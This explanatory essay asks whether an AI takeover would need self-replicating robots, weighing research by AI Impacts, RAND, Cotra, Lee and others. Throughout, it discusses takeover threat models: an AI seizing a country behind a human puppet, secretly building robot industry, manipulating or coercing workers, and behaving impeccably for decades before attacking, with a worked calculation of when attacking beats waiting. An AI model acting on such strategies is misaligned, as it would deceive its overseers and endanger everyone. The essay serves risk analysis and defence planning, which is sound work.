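# Does an AI takeover need self-replicating robots?

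## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive it. Warnings about it became mainstream news in September 2026, when AI researchers said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity within ten years, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A common reply is that software cannot dig up ore or repair an electrical transformer, so to manage without people, an AI would first need robots that build more robots, gather their own resources and keep themselves running. On this view, a takeover is science fiction until such robots exist.

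The reply concerns AI systems that act against people. It is less relevant to the other danger Axios describes, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, because a human attacker does not need the AI to keep running afterwards.

### Skynet and its factories

The best-known picture of a takeover comes from the 1984 film *The Terminator* and its sequels. Skynet, a computer network that runs American defences, starts a nuclear war that kills most of humanity, then fights the survivors with armed machines until 2029. Kyle Reese, a soldier from that future, describes them as "Patrol machines built in automated factories" (Shmoop, *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes*).

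The plot depends on those factories. In the second film's chronology, the war begins in 1997 and Skynet is still running in a ruined world in 2029. For those 32 years, someone or something has to generate its electricity, replace its worn parts and make its chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, estimates that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years. With hardware like that, Skynet would have had to replace all its processors at least four times before 2029.

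In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economist Noah Smith writes that to carry out the Terminator plot safely, an AI would have to control automated mining and refining of minerals, chipmaking, data centre construction and robot manufacturing. The AI production chain is everything that goes into making and running AI: these industries, the power plants, and the people who now work at every stage.

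Reese also says that some people "were kept alive" to work, loading bodies. Shmoop finds it odd that the machines would use people for a job they could have built machines to do. But forced labour is an alternative to robots, and researchers who take the subject seriously also discuss it.

### The sceptic's argument, premise by premise

Written out, the practical reply has five steps:

1. AI runs on hardware.
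2. Hardware needs physical upkeep: electricity, repairs and, in time, replacement.
3. At present only people can do that upkeep.
4. An AI that removed people, or defied them, would therefore lose its hardware and fail.
5. So a takeover must wait for self-replicating robots.

AI Impacts argues for most of this in detail, though only against the scenario in which an AI kills everyone at once. People run the power plants and make replacements for the countless parts that break. The newest chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key firms at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers carry it in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed these people would destroy the system that sustains it. *The AI apocalypse myth*, an essay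 on the forum LessWrong, calls this mass suicide by the machines and adds that the dependence is one-way, since people can live without AI.

Several of the steps matter more than they first seem to. Premise 3 is true as of a certain date and could later become false. Readers who replied to the LessWrong essay raised this point, and one noted that Uber tried to develop driverless cars even though it needed human drivers to make money. The essay's author agreed that AI systems would one day manage without people, but argued that slow-moving machinery would make that day distant. The remaining disagreement was about how long it would take.

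Premise 4 joins two different acts. People whom an AI has defied, deceived or frightened can still repair a turbine, unlike people it has killed, though whether they would is a separate question. The premise is also reassuring only under an assumption about the AI's motives. AI Impacts says its argument applies to an AI with long-term goals, for which survival is useful. An AI without such goals could kill everyone and then stop running when the electricity failed, although, as the group notes, it would also have less reason to seek power in the first place.

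The last step, from "someone must do the upkeep" to "robots must do it", holds only if people will not do the work and no other technology can.

### Three outcomes that the argument runs together

"Takeover" can mean at least three things that might require robots, and the five premises are more relevant to some of them than to others. *Taking control* means that AI systems gain decisive power. *Keeping control* means that they hold that power for years, despite breakdowns, shortages and human resistance. *Outliving people* means that they keep running after the last human has died.

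Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover and extinction separately in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. A takeover happens when AI systems that badly violate their developers' intentions, and that no other human group controls, seize effectively all power, other than by striking deals with people and largely honouring them. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Greenblatt guesses that extinction would follow about a quarter of takeovers, and that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average. These are rough personal estimates, and others disagree sharply. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the death of everyone as overwhelmingly the likelier result. Levin, in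 *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between. Even if a takeover would nearly always end in extinction, the distinction matters for the question about robots, because AI systems might take control well before the deaths.

Causing human extinction is also different from surviving it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, another forum essay, distinguishes three outcomes. An AI could kill everyone, itself included, or rule by enslaving people, without robots in either case. It would need machinery that runs independently of people only if it were to rule a world without them.

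For example, suppose that an AI has gained control of a government through blackmail and forged orders, and that a power station's two hundred technicians still come to work because they want their wages. Premise 3 is true here, since only people can maintain the turbines, but it has not stopped the AI from taking control. If the technicians then die, premise 3 means that the turbines will fail and the data centres with them, so the AI will not outlive people. Whether premise 3 stops the AI from keeping control depends on whether the technicians still come to work once they learn whom they are working for.

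### What must come before, and what could come after

Self-replicating robots could be necessary for an AI takeover without having to exist when it begins. Much of the disagreement about robots is about the order of events.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues looked for ways an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reports that the AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because some people would survive the initial attack, and it would have to kill them after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that the attempt would fail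 without all four, though this finding applies only to extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had studied the wrong moment. Those who seize power by force rarely do it by killing everyone. The group's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Once an AI had control, the group argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The analogy is limited because the Dutch surrendered to a human army that could occupy the country and arrest people. But if an AI can take control first, it can then use the labour of the people it controls to build whatever extinction requires.

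In the scenario from the forum essay on robotic infrastructure, the robots come after the AI first seizes power and before human extinction. The AI takes power in one country behind a human puppet, spends perhaps a year there having robots build robots, and only then attacks everyone else.

On every account, to outlive people, an AI must be able to do without them before the last person dies. How much earlier it must reach that point is an open question, as is whether a takeover could already have happened by then.

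### Self-sufficient AI, self-replicating robots and self-copying software

Three terms are easy to confuse because all of them describe something that keeps itself going.

The broadest definition comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk at the research organisation METR. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems together with the physical infrastructure that supports them: their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The systems must be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

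This is a demanding test. Just to avoid powering down, the AI systems would have to operate swarms of robots that repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To multiply, they could at first make their code more efficient and run more copies on the hardware they had. Later they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. To continue after that, they would need substitutes for whatever ran short and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

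Cotra also makes the definition depend on deployment as well as capability. An AI might be able to run every stage of its own production and still not be self-sufficient, because people had never handed the stages over. If people still built and maintained the power plants by hand on the day they all died, even a very able AI might struggle to produce robots before the grid failed. Cotra regards this as an advantage of the definition, expecting that AI companies and chip makers will rush to automate as soon as they can, with a lag of no more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a longer lag has a real disagreement with her about the future, and the definition brings it into the open. (She thinks it more likely than not that AI will pass the test within ten years.)

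In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes the point at which machines could just barely keep producing AI without people from the much later point at which people would only get in the way. Self-sufficiency requires reaching only the first point, while military dominance by machines belongs to the later stage.

*Self-replicating robots* are a set of machines that can together make every machine in the set, even if no single robot can copy itself. For example, an excavator, a furnace, a machine shop and an assembly robot would qualify if together they could produce another of each. Such a set may still depend on outside supplies, and its closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that it provides for itself. Self-replicating robots would not necessarily make an AI self-sufficient, since they might rely on control chips from a human-run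 factory to copy themselves.

*Software self-copying* is a much smaller feat, in which an AI program copies itself to other computers that people built and maintain. It has already happened. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere that uses AI models to break into computers, then uses their processors to work out how to infect more. Clark calls the virus "self-sufficient", which is true in the sense that it needs no server of its own. But it is far from self-sufficient by Cotra's test, because every machine it could spread to needs people to power and repair it.

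### Reassurance and warning sign

People put the claim about robots to two uses, and the uses demand different things of it.

Used as reassurance, the claim suggests that there is still time. Smith writes that robotics is still fairly rudimentary and that AI will need people as its agents in the physical world "for years to come", which leaves time to work out how to prevent a robot uprising. Smith worries most about a terrorist using AI to design viruses, which would not require a robot army. The claim is reassuring about takeover as a whole only if the need for human labour would prevent an AI from taking control, and not only from outliving people. Live Science's tongue-in-cheek *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* challenges that condition by pointing out that many people already build server farms, add chip-making capacity and expand the power supply without having been enslaved.

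If the claim is right, an AI's attempts to supply and maintain itself could serve as a warning sign. AI Impacts argues that an AI would have to try running its own supply chain before it could be confident of succeeding, and that people would find it much easier to notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than to find out whether it was lying about its goals. Cotra also suggests that a current model attempting a takeover would take steps towards greater self-sufficiency, which people could watch for. She warns against waiting for full self-sufficiency before introducing safeguards, since AI systems might plausibly hold firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks.

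In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is much more doubtful than she is that AI will manage without people soon. They discuss a more gradual measure, the number of people needed to keep today's AI systems going. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and she would like someone to map the whole production chain and track the number as it falls. She argues that at a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain a takeover. The number may be hard to measure near the end, because Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and no one is sure whether the AI systems could do without them.

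## Would an AI that killed everyone need machines to replace them?

Of the three outcomes, outliving people most clearly seems to require robots, because AI hardware needs upkeep and no people would be left to provide it. Sceptics often go further and conclude that an AI without such robots would never kill everyone, because it would be killing itself. That conclusion assumes that the AI wants to survive and understands that it needs people to maintain its hardware.

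### Everyone dropping dead at once

The best-known claim that sceptics dispute comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, Yudkowsky writes that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that killing everyone would not be enough for the AI to win, since both sides can lose. The group calls this outcome murder-suicide, because without anyone to maintain its hardware, the AI would eventually stop working too.

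Yudkowsky's sentence, though, ends a longer passage in which the AI becomes independent of humans before it kills them. The passage begins with the claim that a sufficiently capable AI, given even a moderate connection to the outside world, could easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". Yudkowsky's usual example is nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, and so need no power stations or factories. AI Impacts also posted its argument on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). One reader there pointed out that, on Yudkowsky's assumptions, anything able to kill everyone in an instant must already have secured its independence.

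So both sides agree that an AI which wants to survive must become independent first. They disagree about how hard that is.

*One does not simply replace the humans*, another LessWrong essay, disputes that such machines could make an AI independent of people. It argues that machines so small could not hold the computing power of an advanced AI, which would have to direct them from outside through a connection set up by a person it had duped. People would notice the resulting factory and respond with "maximum hostility" long before it had produced replacements for them. The essay describes an AI as being as outmatched in the physical world as people are in the digital one. One reader thought the machines might spread too fast for anyone to suppress them. Another accepted that a sudden, total takeover was unlikely but was not much reassured, because people could lose power first and die later.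 Nobody has built machines of this kind, so the dispute rests on theory.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect an AI to seek independence from human workers early, whether or not it means to kill anyone. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, an interviewer from the Bankless podcast relayed the objection that even Yudkowsky's doomsday story relies on people to do the physical work. Yudkowsky answered that a mind thinking thousands of times faster than a person would not be content to rely on human workers, however many people volunteered, because people are "glacially slow".

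### Learning the work before the workers are gone

AI Impacts considers several ways an AI that wanted to survive might get around the problem. The simplest is to work everything out after everyone is dead. The group accepts that an AI might manage this, but objects that it would be risking its survival on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human ones would help less than they seem to, because most people have such hands and still couldn't run a chip factory without learning how.

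A reader of the LessWrong version expected a future AI to recover or recreate any human skill before long, provided it knew that people had once had the skill and could see and handle objects as well as they did. This is plausible given unlimited time. But the AI's existing hardware would be wearing out while it learned, so how fast it could learn matters more than whether it could learn the skill at all.

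The AI could instead practise while people were still alive. AI Impacts' main reply is that people could notice the practice and treat it as a warning sign. People might also ask an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself, for example by designing von Neumann probes, which are hypothetical spacecraft that copy themselves using materials they find. The group considers this request obviously dangerous.

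The reply works only if an AI running a supply chain looks suspicious. If mining companies, utilities and chip makers pay AI systems to run their operations, the systems get their practice in the open, their customers are pleased, and people who see it have little reason for alarm. The rush to automate that Cotra expects would look much like this.

A third option is for the AI to enslave or persuade people with the necessary skills until it has acquired those skills itself. AI Impacts thinks this would be significantly harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the AI would need the cooperation of specialists around the world who may have little in common ideologically. The AI would also have to postpone killing these people for as long as it needed them. One reader of the forum version expected that even the cheapest and quickest path to self-sufficiency would involve keeping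 a number of people alive, possibly for several human generations.

### Seen from the AI's side

The most useful criticism of the post is a comment under it on the AI Impacts blog. The commenter agrees that an AI seeking power would need people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long. In the commenter's view, the post can't answer this because it lists obstacles without any attempt to solve them as an AI in that position would, and so misses obvious partial remedies. The commenter suggests starting with a person who has as much influence as companies might realistically give an AI in the next decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people.

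An AI could probably get quite a lot in place before it killed everyone. A finance chief could approve a warehouse of spare processors, a solar farm next to the data centre and a contract for maintenance robots, and each would look like a sensible precaution. None of them would make the AI self-sufficient, but together they would lengthen the time it could last without human help.

That extra time matters because an AI would not need everything in place on the day it attacked. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI alignment: would a lazy self preservation instinct be...*, one participant argues that an AI would only need to be confident of getting chip factories later. Even refuelling power plants could wait, perhaps for a long while, if data centres were the only customers left. Striking early would still risk failing to build the rest of its infrastructure in time, but waiting would give people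 a chance to shut it down or launch a rival AI with different goals.

Whether an AI does better to attack immediately or wait can depend on how likely it is to be stopped while it prepares. To use made-up numbers, suppose an AI puts its chance of rebuilding at 30 per cent after an immediate attack and 90 per cent after years of preparation, but sees a three-in-four chance that people or a rival will stop it before it is ready. Waiting then succeeds 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5 per cent of the time, so attacking immediately is better. If the chance of being stopped is only one in two, waiting succeeds 45 per cent of the time and is better. So even an AI that plans carefully and wants to survive might attack before it could manage without people, if it thought it would probably be stopped while it waited. AI Impacts calls such a gamble unacceptable, but that is true only if the AI has a safer option.

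*Extinction Attacks*, an essay on Substack, gives rough deadlines for rebuilding. An AI would have to take over power generation and the necessary parts of the grid within hours or days. Other capabilities could follow over weeks, months or years, but within a few years it would have to make computing hardware faster than the old hardware failed. For instance, if processors last about six years, roughly a sixth of them need replacing every year, so an AI running on 12 million would need some 2 million new ones annually to keep the same number running. An AI that missed these deadlines would have gained only a few years of safety. *Extinction Attacks* concludes that an AI should wait to attack until it has enough robots, or enough obedient human workers, spread across numerous countries.

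Waiting is risky too, because the more thoroughly an AI prepares, the more chances people have to catch it, and after a failed attack they might hunt down and delete every copy of it. *Extinction Attacks* therefore suggests that such an AI might prefer to bargain with people, to pursue its goals quietly, or to behave impeccably for decades while people hand over more and more authority. *One does not simply replace the humans* adds that a long wait gives other advanced AI systems time to appear, some of which might defend people. All of this makes an early extinction attack less attractive, but it does less to rule out a later one. An AI could cooperate only for as long as it needs people, and one reader of that essay imagined it checking at every step whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop holding back.

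### RAND's four requirements

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study that Vermeer and his colleagues published in May 2025, asks only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they believed this hypothesis because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out.

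The team reached a different conclusion about each of the three threats it examined. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. They accepted that climate manipulation was a true extinction threat and might falsify their hypothesis, although it was unclear to them what an AI would contribute. They did not think extinction could happen by accident in any of the three cases.

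The researchers decided that an AI would need four capabilities, and the one that bears on robots is the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers". The AI would also have to hunt down survivors. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The survivors would include communities that had cut themselves off on purpose. The researchers thought that by the time an AI went looking for them, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". They also thought that an AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to act in the physical world at all.

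RAND's requirement is less demanding than self-sufficiency because the AI only has to last until it has finished hunting for survivors. It could do that with stockpiled parts, a few well-protected sites, and robots that can make repairs but can't build more robots. Cotra's test requires AI systems to keep running indefinitely, which means they need mines and chip factories. An AI could therefore meet RAND's requirement, cause human extinction, and break down permanently a few years later.

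RAND's requirement is most convincing for disease, where isolated groups might outlast the outbreak. For climate manipulation, The Sociable lists three minimum capabilities: large-scale chemical production, concealment and the objective of causing extinction. Running without people is not among them, which makes sense because a heated planet would stay hot after the machines responsible had stopped. The report also warns that a shrunken population in a collapsed society might succumb to a later natural disaster, even if there were at first enough survivors to recover. In either case, people could die out without the AI doing anything more. The team's own cases therefore don't fully support Vermeer's conclusion that an extinction attempt would fail unless the AI had all four capabilities.

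### Robots first, extinction later

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI would seize control before it killed everyone. The robotic-infrastructure argument follows the same order of events, with reasons for each step.

Nanotechnology is useful in stories about AI takeover because self-copying microscopic machines would be quick to make and hard to see, would replace human labour, and would leave people no time to hit back. Conventional robots are worse on every count. People could see an AI building them and attack before it had finished, and an AI that still depended on the grid and a few data centres would be exposed to sabotage and air strikes. But many people doubt that this kind of nanotechnology is possible, and many doubt that superintelligence is, so a scenario that needs both strikes them as doubly unlikely. The question is therefore whether an AI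 could still kill everyone and carry on in a world with neither.

The AI starts with a single country because governments differ, and a method that captured one might fail on another. It hides behind a human puppet because other states might attack if they knew an AI was in control. Its robots would include humanoids to operate machinery designed for people. Chip factories would be the hardest part of the robot economy to build. The AI can't attack everyone else until that economy is large enough and well hidden enough to survive retaliation.

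The build-up of robots is the weak point in this argument, which includes no calculation to support its figure of about a year. The robot economy would have to grow to something like the size of the present world economy while staying secret, perhaps underground, and the larger it grew, the harder it would be to hide. The delay would also give rival AI systems time to capture other countries. Anyone who thinks foreign intelligence agencies would notice an industrial build-up on this scale has good reason to doubt this version of the story.

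Other versions don't require secrecy. In *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a scenario posted on a forum, the hard part of killing humanity is automating the economy. The AI systems want the economy to keep working after all its manual workers are dead. They therefore wait while Russia, China and the United States adopt robots for industry and war, each afraid of falling behind, and the AI systems perhaps start a conflict to keep up the pressure. A separate RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that millions of widely used robots could be "a software update away" from embodying a hostile AI. If so, people would build the replacement workforce for their own reasons, and an AI would only have to take it over.

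All of these versions still require machines, although Cotra thinks AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people. The versions differ in how much warning people would have. People might discover a robot economy built in secret, but one built openly would look like economic growth.

### An AI that dies with its victims

All of these arguments are about what a competent, far-sighted AI would choose. Having nobody left to repair the data centres would not physically prevent an AI from killing everyone. An AI that did not care about its future, or misunderstood it, could go ahead, and so could people using an AI as a tool.

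AI Impacts says its argument does not apply to an AI without long-term goals. The group offers the reassurance that such an AI would have less reason to seek power. This relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different aims to want the same means, such as survival and resources. A weaker tendency makes mass killing less likely but still possible, since people could obstruct a short-term goal too. The group points out that humans sometimes commit murder-suicide, and it considers the AI equivalent a real problem, though a lesser one than an AI that kills to gain power.

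An AI might also want human extinction as an end in itself. *One does not simply replace the humans* treats a genocidal AI with no interest in self-preservation as the worst case, but notes that pockets of people might survive and the AI would no longer be around to check. The same difficulty led RAND to its requirement about maintainers. An AI that wanted everyone dead would therefore have a reason to keep running until it had confirmed that no one was left, but not indefinitely.

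An AI that misjudges its own abilities may be the most realistic exception. A reader of the AI Impacts argument on LessWrong describes this case as "nuclear meltdown rather than nuclear war". The reader imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 stunt in which someone gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity. The successor plays an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and seizes enough computing power, communications and electricity to do terrible damage. Later it needs maintenance and tries to contact the right people, but nobody answers, and it runs down. The reader worries about systems that can cause great harm but can't avoid harming themselves, which might arrive sooner than a superintelligence. Another reader observed that AI systems so far combine narrow superhuman skill with "very inhuman failure-modes", so an AI could make a blunder that no human strategist would.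 However, RAND found that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause, even for an AI that was trying to. An AI careless enough to overlook its need for human maintenance seems more likely to cause a catastrophe with many survivors.

The other danger that Axios describes is people who want destruction. In that case, the AI needs no motive of its own. The attackers supply the goal and do the physical work, and some of them expect to die. They would still face the problem of isolated survivors, and would probably be less able to solve it than a machine.

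These exceptions affect which defences would work. *Extinction Attacks* proposes keeping the AI supply chain reliant on human labour, and keeping data centres on national grids instead of giving them their own power, so that an AI could never be sure of surviving an attack on humanity. These measures might deter an AI that plans ahead, but not a reckless one or a person with a weapon. Vermeer's recommendations, which include fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for new diseases, would help against all three.

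## Could an AI take control while people still do the physical work?

An AI that leaves people alive does not have to replace them, because they can keep mining, wiring and repairing. It only needs enough of them to keep working after it takes control, whether or not they know that it has. Self-replicating robots therefore look least necessary for taking and keeping control. The main counterargument is that people can refuse to work.

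### Ruling through other people's labour

Human rulers have always depended on work that other people do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and basic functions such as tax collection depend more on voluntary compliance than on constant force.

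In a 2023 essay for Understanding AI, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, Lee uses the history of the atomic bomb to argue that intelligence alone would not put an AI in this position. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb, but he could not build one by himself and take over the world. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, the Manhattan Project went on to employ tens of thousands of people, and President Truman decided how to use the bomb. Lee expects a brilliant AI to be in Szilard's position, with ideas but no workers or factories.

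President Truman controlled the atomic bomb without being able to build one, because the people who built it worked for institutions that answered to his office. An AI without robots would need a similar position, or influence over someone who held one.

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do any work a person can do remotely, so there would be plenty of AIs to plan and supervise, but they would need people to do the physical work.

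Sceptics doubt that an AI could win people over. Lee points out that people trust old friends more than strangers, and that an AI would need co-conspirators who kept its secrets from their families for months or years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They note that existing tests of AI persuasion involve only small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity.

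There is some evidence that a few people will go further. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a 2026 research note from the funding group Multiplier, mentions people who came to believe that an AI was sentient, grew attached to it and tried to do what they thought it wanted. These cases are only weak evidence that an AI could recruit the particular engineer it needs.

However, these doubts apply much more to conspirators than to employees. A technician who repairs a transformer for a wage is not, as far as she can see, acting against her own interests. An AI might need only a few loyal people, as long as many others kept doing their jobs.

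### Using the industry that people have already built

*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it developed something better. It could run on computers that people had made and take over existing industrial machines. It could then use today's robots to build better robot factories, or today's laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. The supplement argues that humans had to build an industrial civilisation from nothing, while a superintelligence would start with one already in place.

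This answers part of Lee's case. He imagines sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years. The expert would starve or be killed by Neanderthals before making a gun. Human power comes from large societies of specialists, whose tools depend on many layers of other tools. An AI that appeared today would find all those layers already working.

The AI would also find people operating them, and the piggybacking argument barely covers how it would get those people to cooperate. Controlling a machine's software doesn't always give control of the machine. Lee gives the example of a 2015 attack in which hackers with suspected ties to Russia broke into computers that ran part of Ukraine's power grid. About 200,000 people lost electricity, but utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. An AI that wanted to use the grid, not just disrupt it, would need workers like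 these to support it or not to know what they were helping.

If an AI had people to do the physical work, the robots could come later. The Existential Risk Observatory relies on this order of events in its answer to RAND, arguing that an AI that already holds power can choose its own means and take its time. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, describes how superintelligent AI systems might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones, as an intermediate step towards a robot economy. The workers would then be building their own replacements, so their power to stop the project would shrink as the robots took over more of the work.

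### Cameras, earpieces and the number of people

AI-directed labour is physical work that people do under detailed instructions from an AI. In the example that Cotra and Lee discuss, workers wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces. If a pump fails, the AI views it through the camera, tells the worker which valve to close and which bolt to loosen, and watches the result before giving the next instruction. The AI provides the expertise but relies on the worker's hands, balance and sense of touch.

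Lee accepts that an AI could run a whole society this way if people were willing. He thinks this would become possible a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people do, but he hopes people would not tolerate it.

An AI can direct human workers only if it knows what to tell them, and much industrial know-how is tacit. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently able AI could learn an unfamiliar task by doing it badly at first. An AI that had taken control without killing anyone could also keep employing the engineers,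 which would be easier.

Lee thinks a society run by AI through earpieces would need tens of millions of people, which is also Cotra's guess for the number sustaining today's AI systems. They disagree about how small that workforce could get before no people were needed at all. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the physical work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. She compares this to factories that are almost fully automated but still need someone to pick things up and put them down.

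Lee does not find this plausible. A robot might do 99 per cent of a job in mining, logging or cable repair, but someone has to be there for the other 1 per cent. If an AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, it needs a person at that mine. Lee is unsure whether the AI would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people, but he is confident it would need more than thousands.

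His argument implies that the number of sites matters as much as the amount of work. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the AI production chain has 20,000 sites and each needs one person present day and night. Covering a 168-hour week takes at least four full-time workers, so the chain needs at least 80,000 people even if robots do nearly everything. To manage with a few thousand people, an AI would have to do without most of those sites or have robots that could deal with surprises. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to be able to do this. Lee expects companies to prefer cheap, specialised machines with a person alongside, which would keep people necessary for longer.

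Lee also doubts that an AI would ever depend on just a thousand people for long. He argues that if it needed so few workers, it could use humanoid robots, even if they broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them.

A yes-or-no test of self-sufficiency gives the same answer, "no", whether AI systems need ten million people or 500, but the two situations are very different for anyone trying to prevent a takeover. To keep ten million people at work, an AI would need something like a functioning economy, with wages, shops and hospitals. Five hundred people could work for a single company, and an AI might recruit that many through threats or persuasion alone. Cotra therefore wants someone to track how many people AI systems still need.

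AI-directed labour could also weaken workers' bargaining power, even if their number stayed the same, by making them easier to replace. Five hundred engineers with rare skills could demand a great deal from an AI that depended on them. The AI would have to concede much less to five hundred people following instructions through earpieces if millions of others could do the same work the next morning.

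### The power to refuse

The strongest form of the opposing case is that people could stop an AI that depends on them. Lee's 2023 essay has a section headed "AI needs us more than we need it". If the people who maintain power supplies and networks stopped work, the AI would eventually stop too. They wouldn't need weapons, because they could simply stay at home. If the AI killed or injured them in return, it would have even fewer people to keep it running.

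Without robots, an AI would have difficulty forcing people to work, because its guards would also be people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces can refuse orders, overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. A government therefore cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits them from. An AI that ruled through human guards would face the same limit.

People could also act more directly, by disconnecting a data centre or running equipment by hand. To preserve that option, Lee recommends keeping the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet and under the control of workers on site. He also wants caution about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones, because any of them could give a hostile AI physical power it would otherwise lack.

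In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Understanding AI, Lee adds that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which would not want to give up their power. People would also have their own AI advisers. For Lee, the question is whether the best AI could become dramatically smarter than people helped by the second-best.

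Karnofsky answers that a balance of power does not protect us if the AI systems share goals that conflict with ours and cooperate against us. In that case, people striking against one AI could not trust their AI advisers. Lee thinks that people will probably still be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals. If he is right, other AIs could support the strike.

The history of technology gives some reason to expect resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the rural rioters who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, film and television writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. But the Luddites' direct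 impact was short-lived, and all these groups knew what they were resisting.

### When people keep working anyway

People cannot use their leverage against an AI if they do not know that it is in charge. Most workers see only a small part of what their work supports. A copper miner does not know which data centre will use the copper, and a technician who takes orders from a familiar manager has little reason to ask who gives the manager orders. Lee's doubts about co-conspirators would then apply only to the few people who knew the truth.

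The AI's control would be harder to hide once it began to use its power. If governments and companies kept making decisions that people hated and could not reverse, more people would try to find out why. Hidden control therefore seems more plausible during a takeover than for decades afterwards, unless the AI wanted little that people would notice or object to.

Even if everyone knew, they might not agree on what to do. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, including those who work for its infrastructure providers. People who had lost jobs or independence because of AI would oppose them. He uses this to argue that society is unlikely to drift quietly into machine rule. But the same division would also make a united human strike less likely, because the workers whose refusal would do the most damage, such as those who maintain servers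 and power supplies, would be among those with the most to lose.

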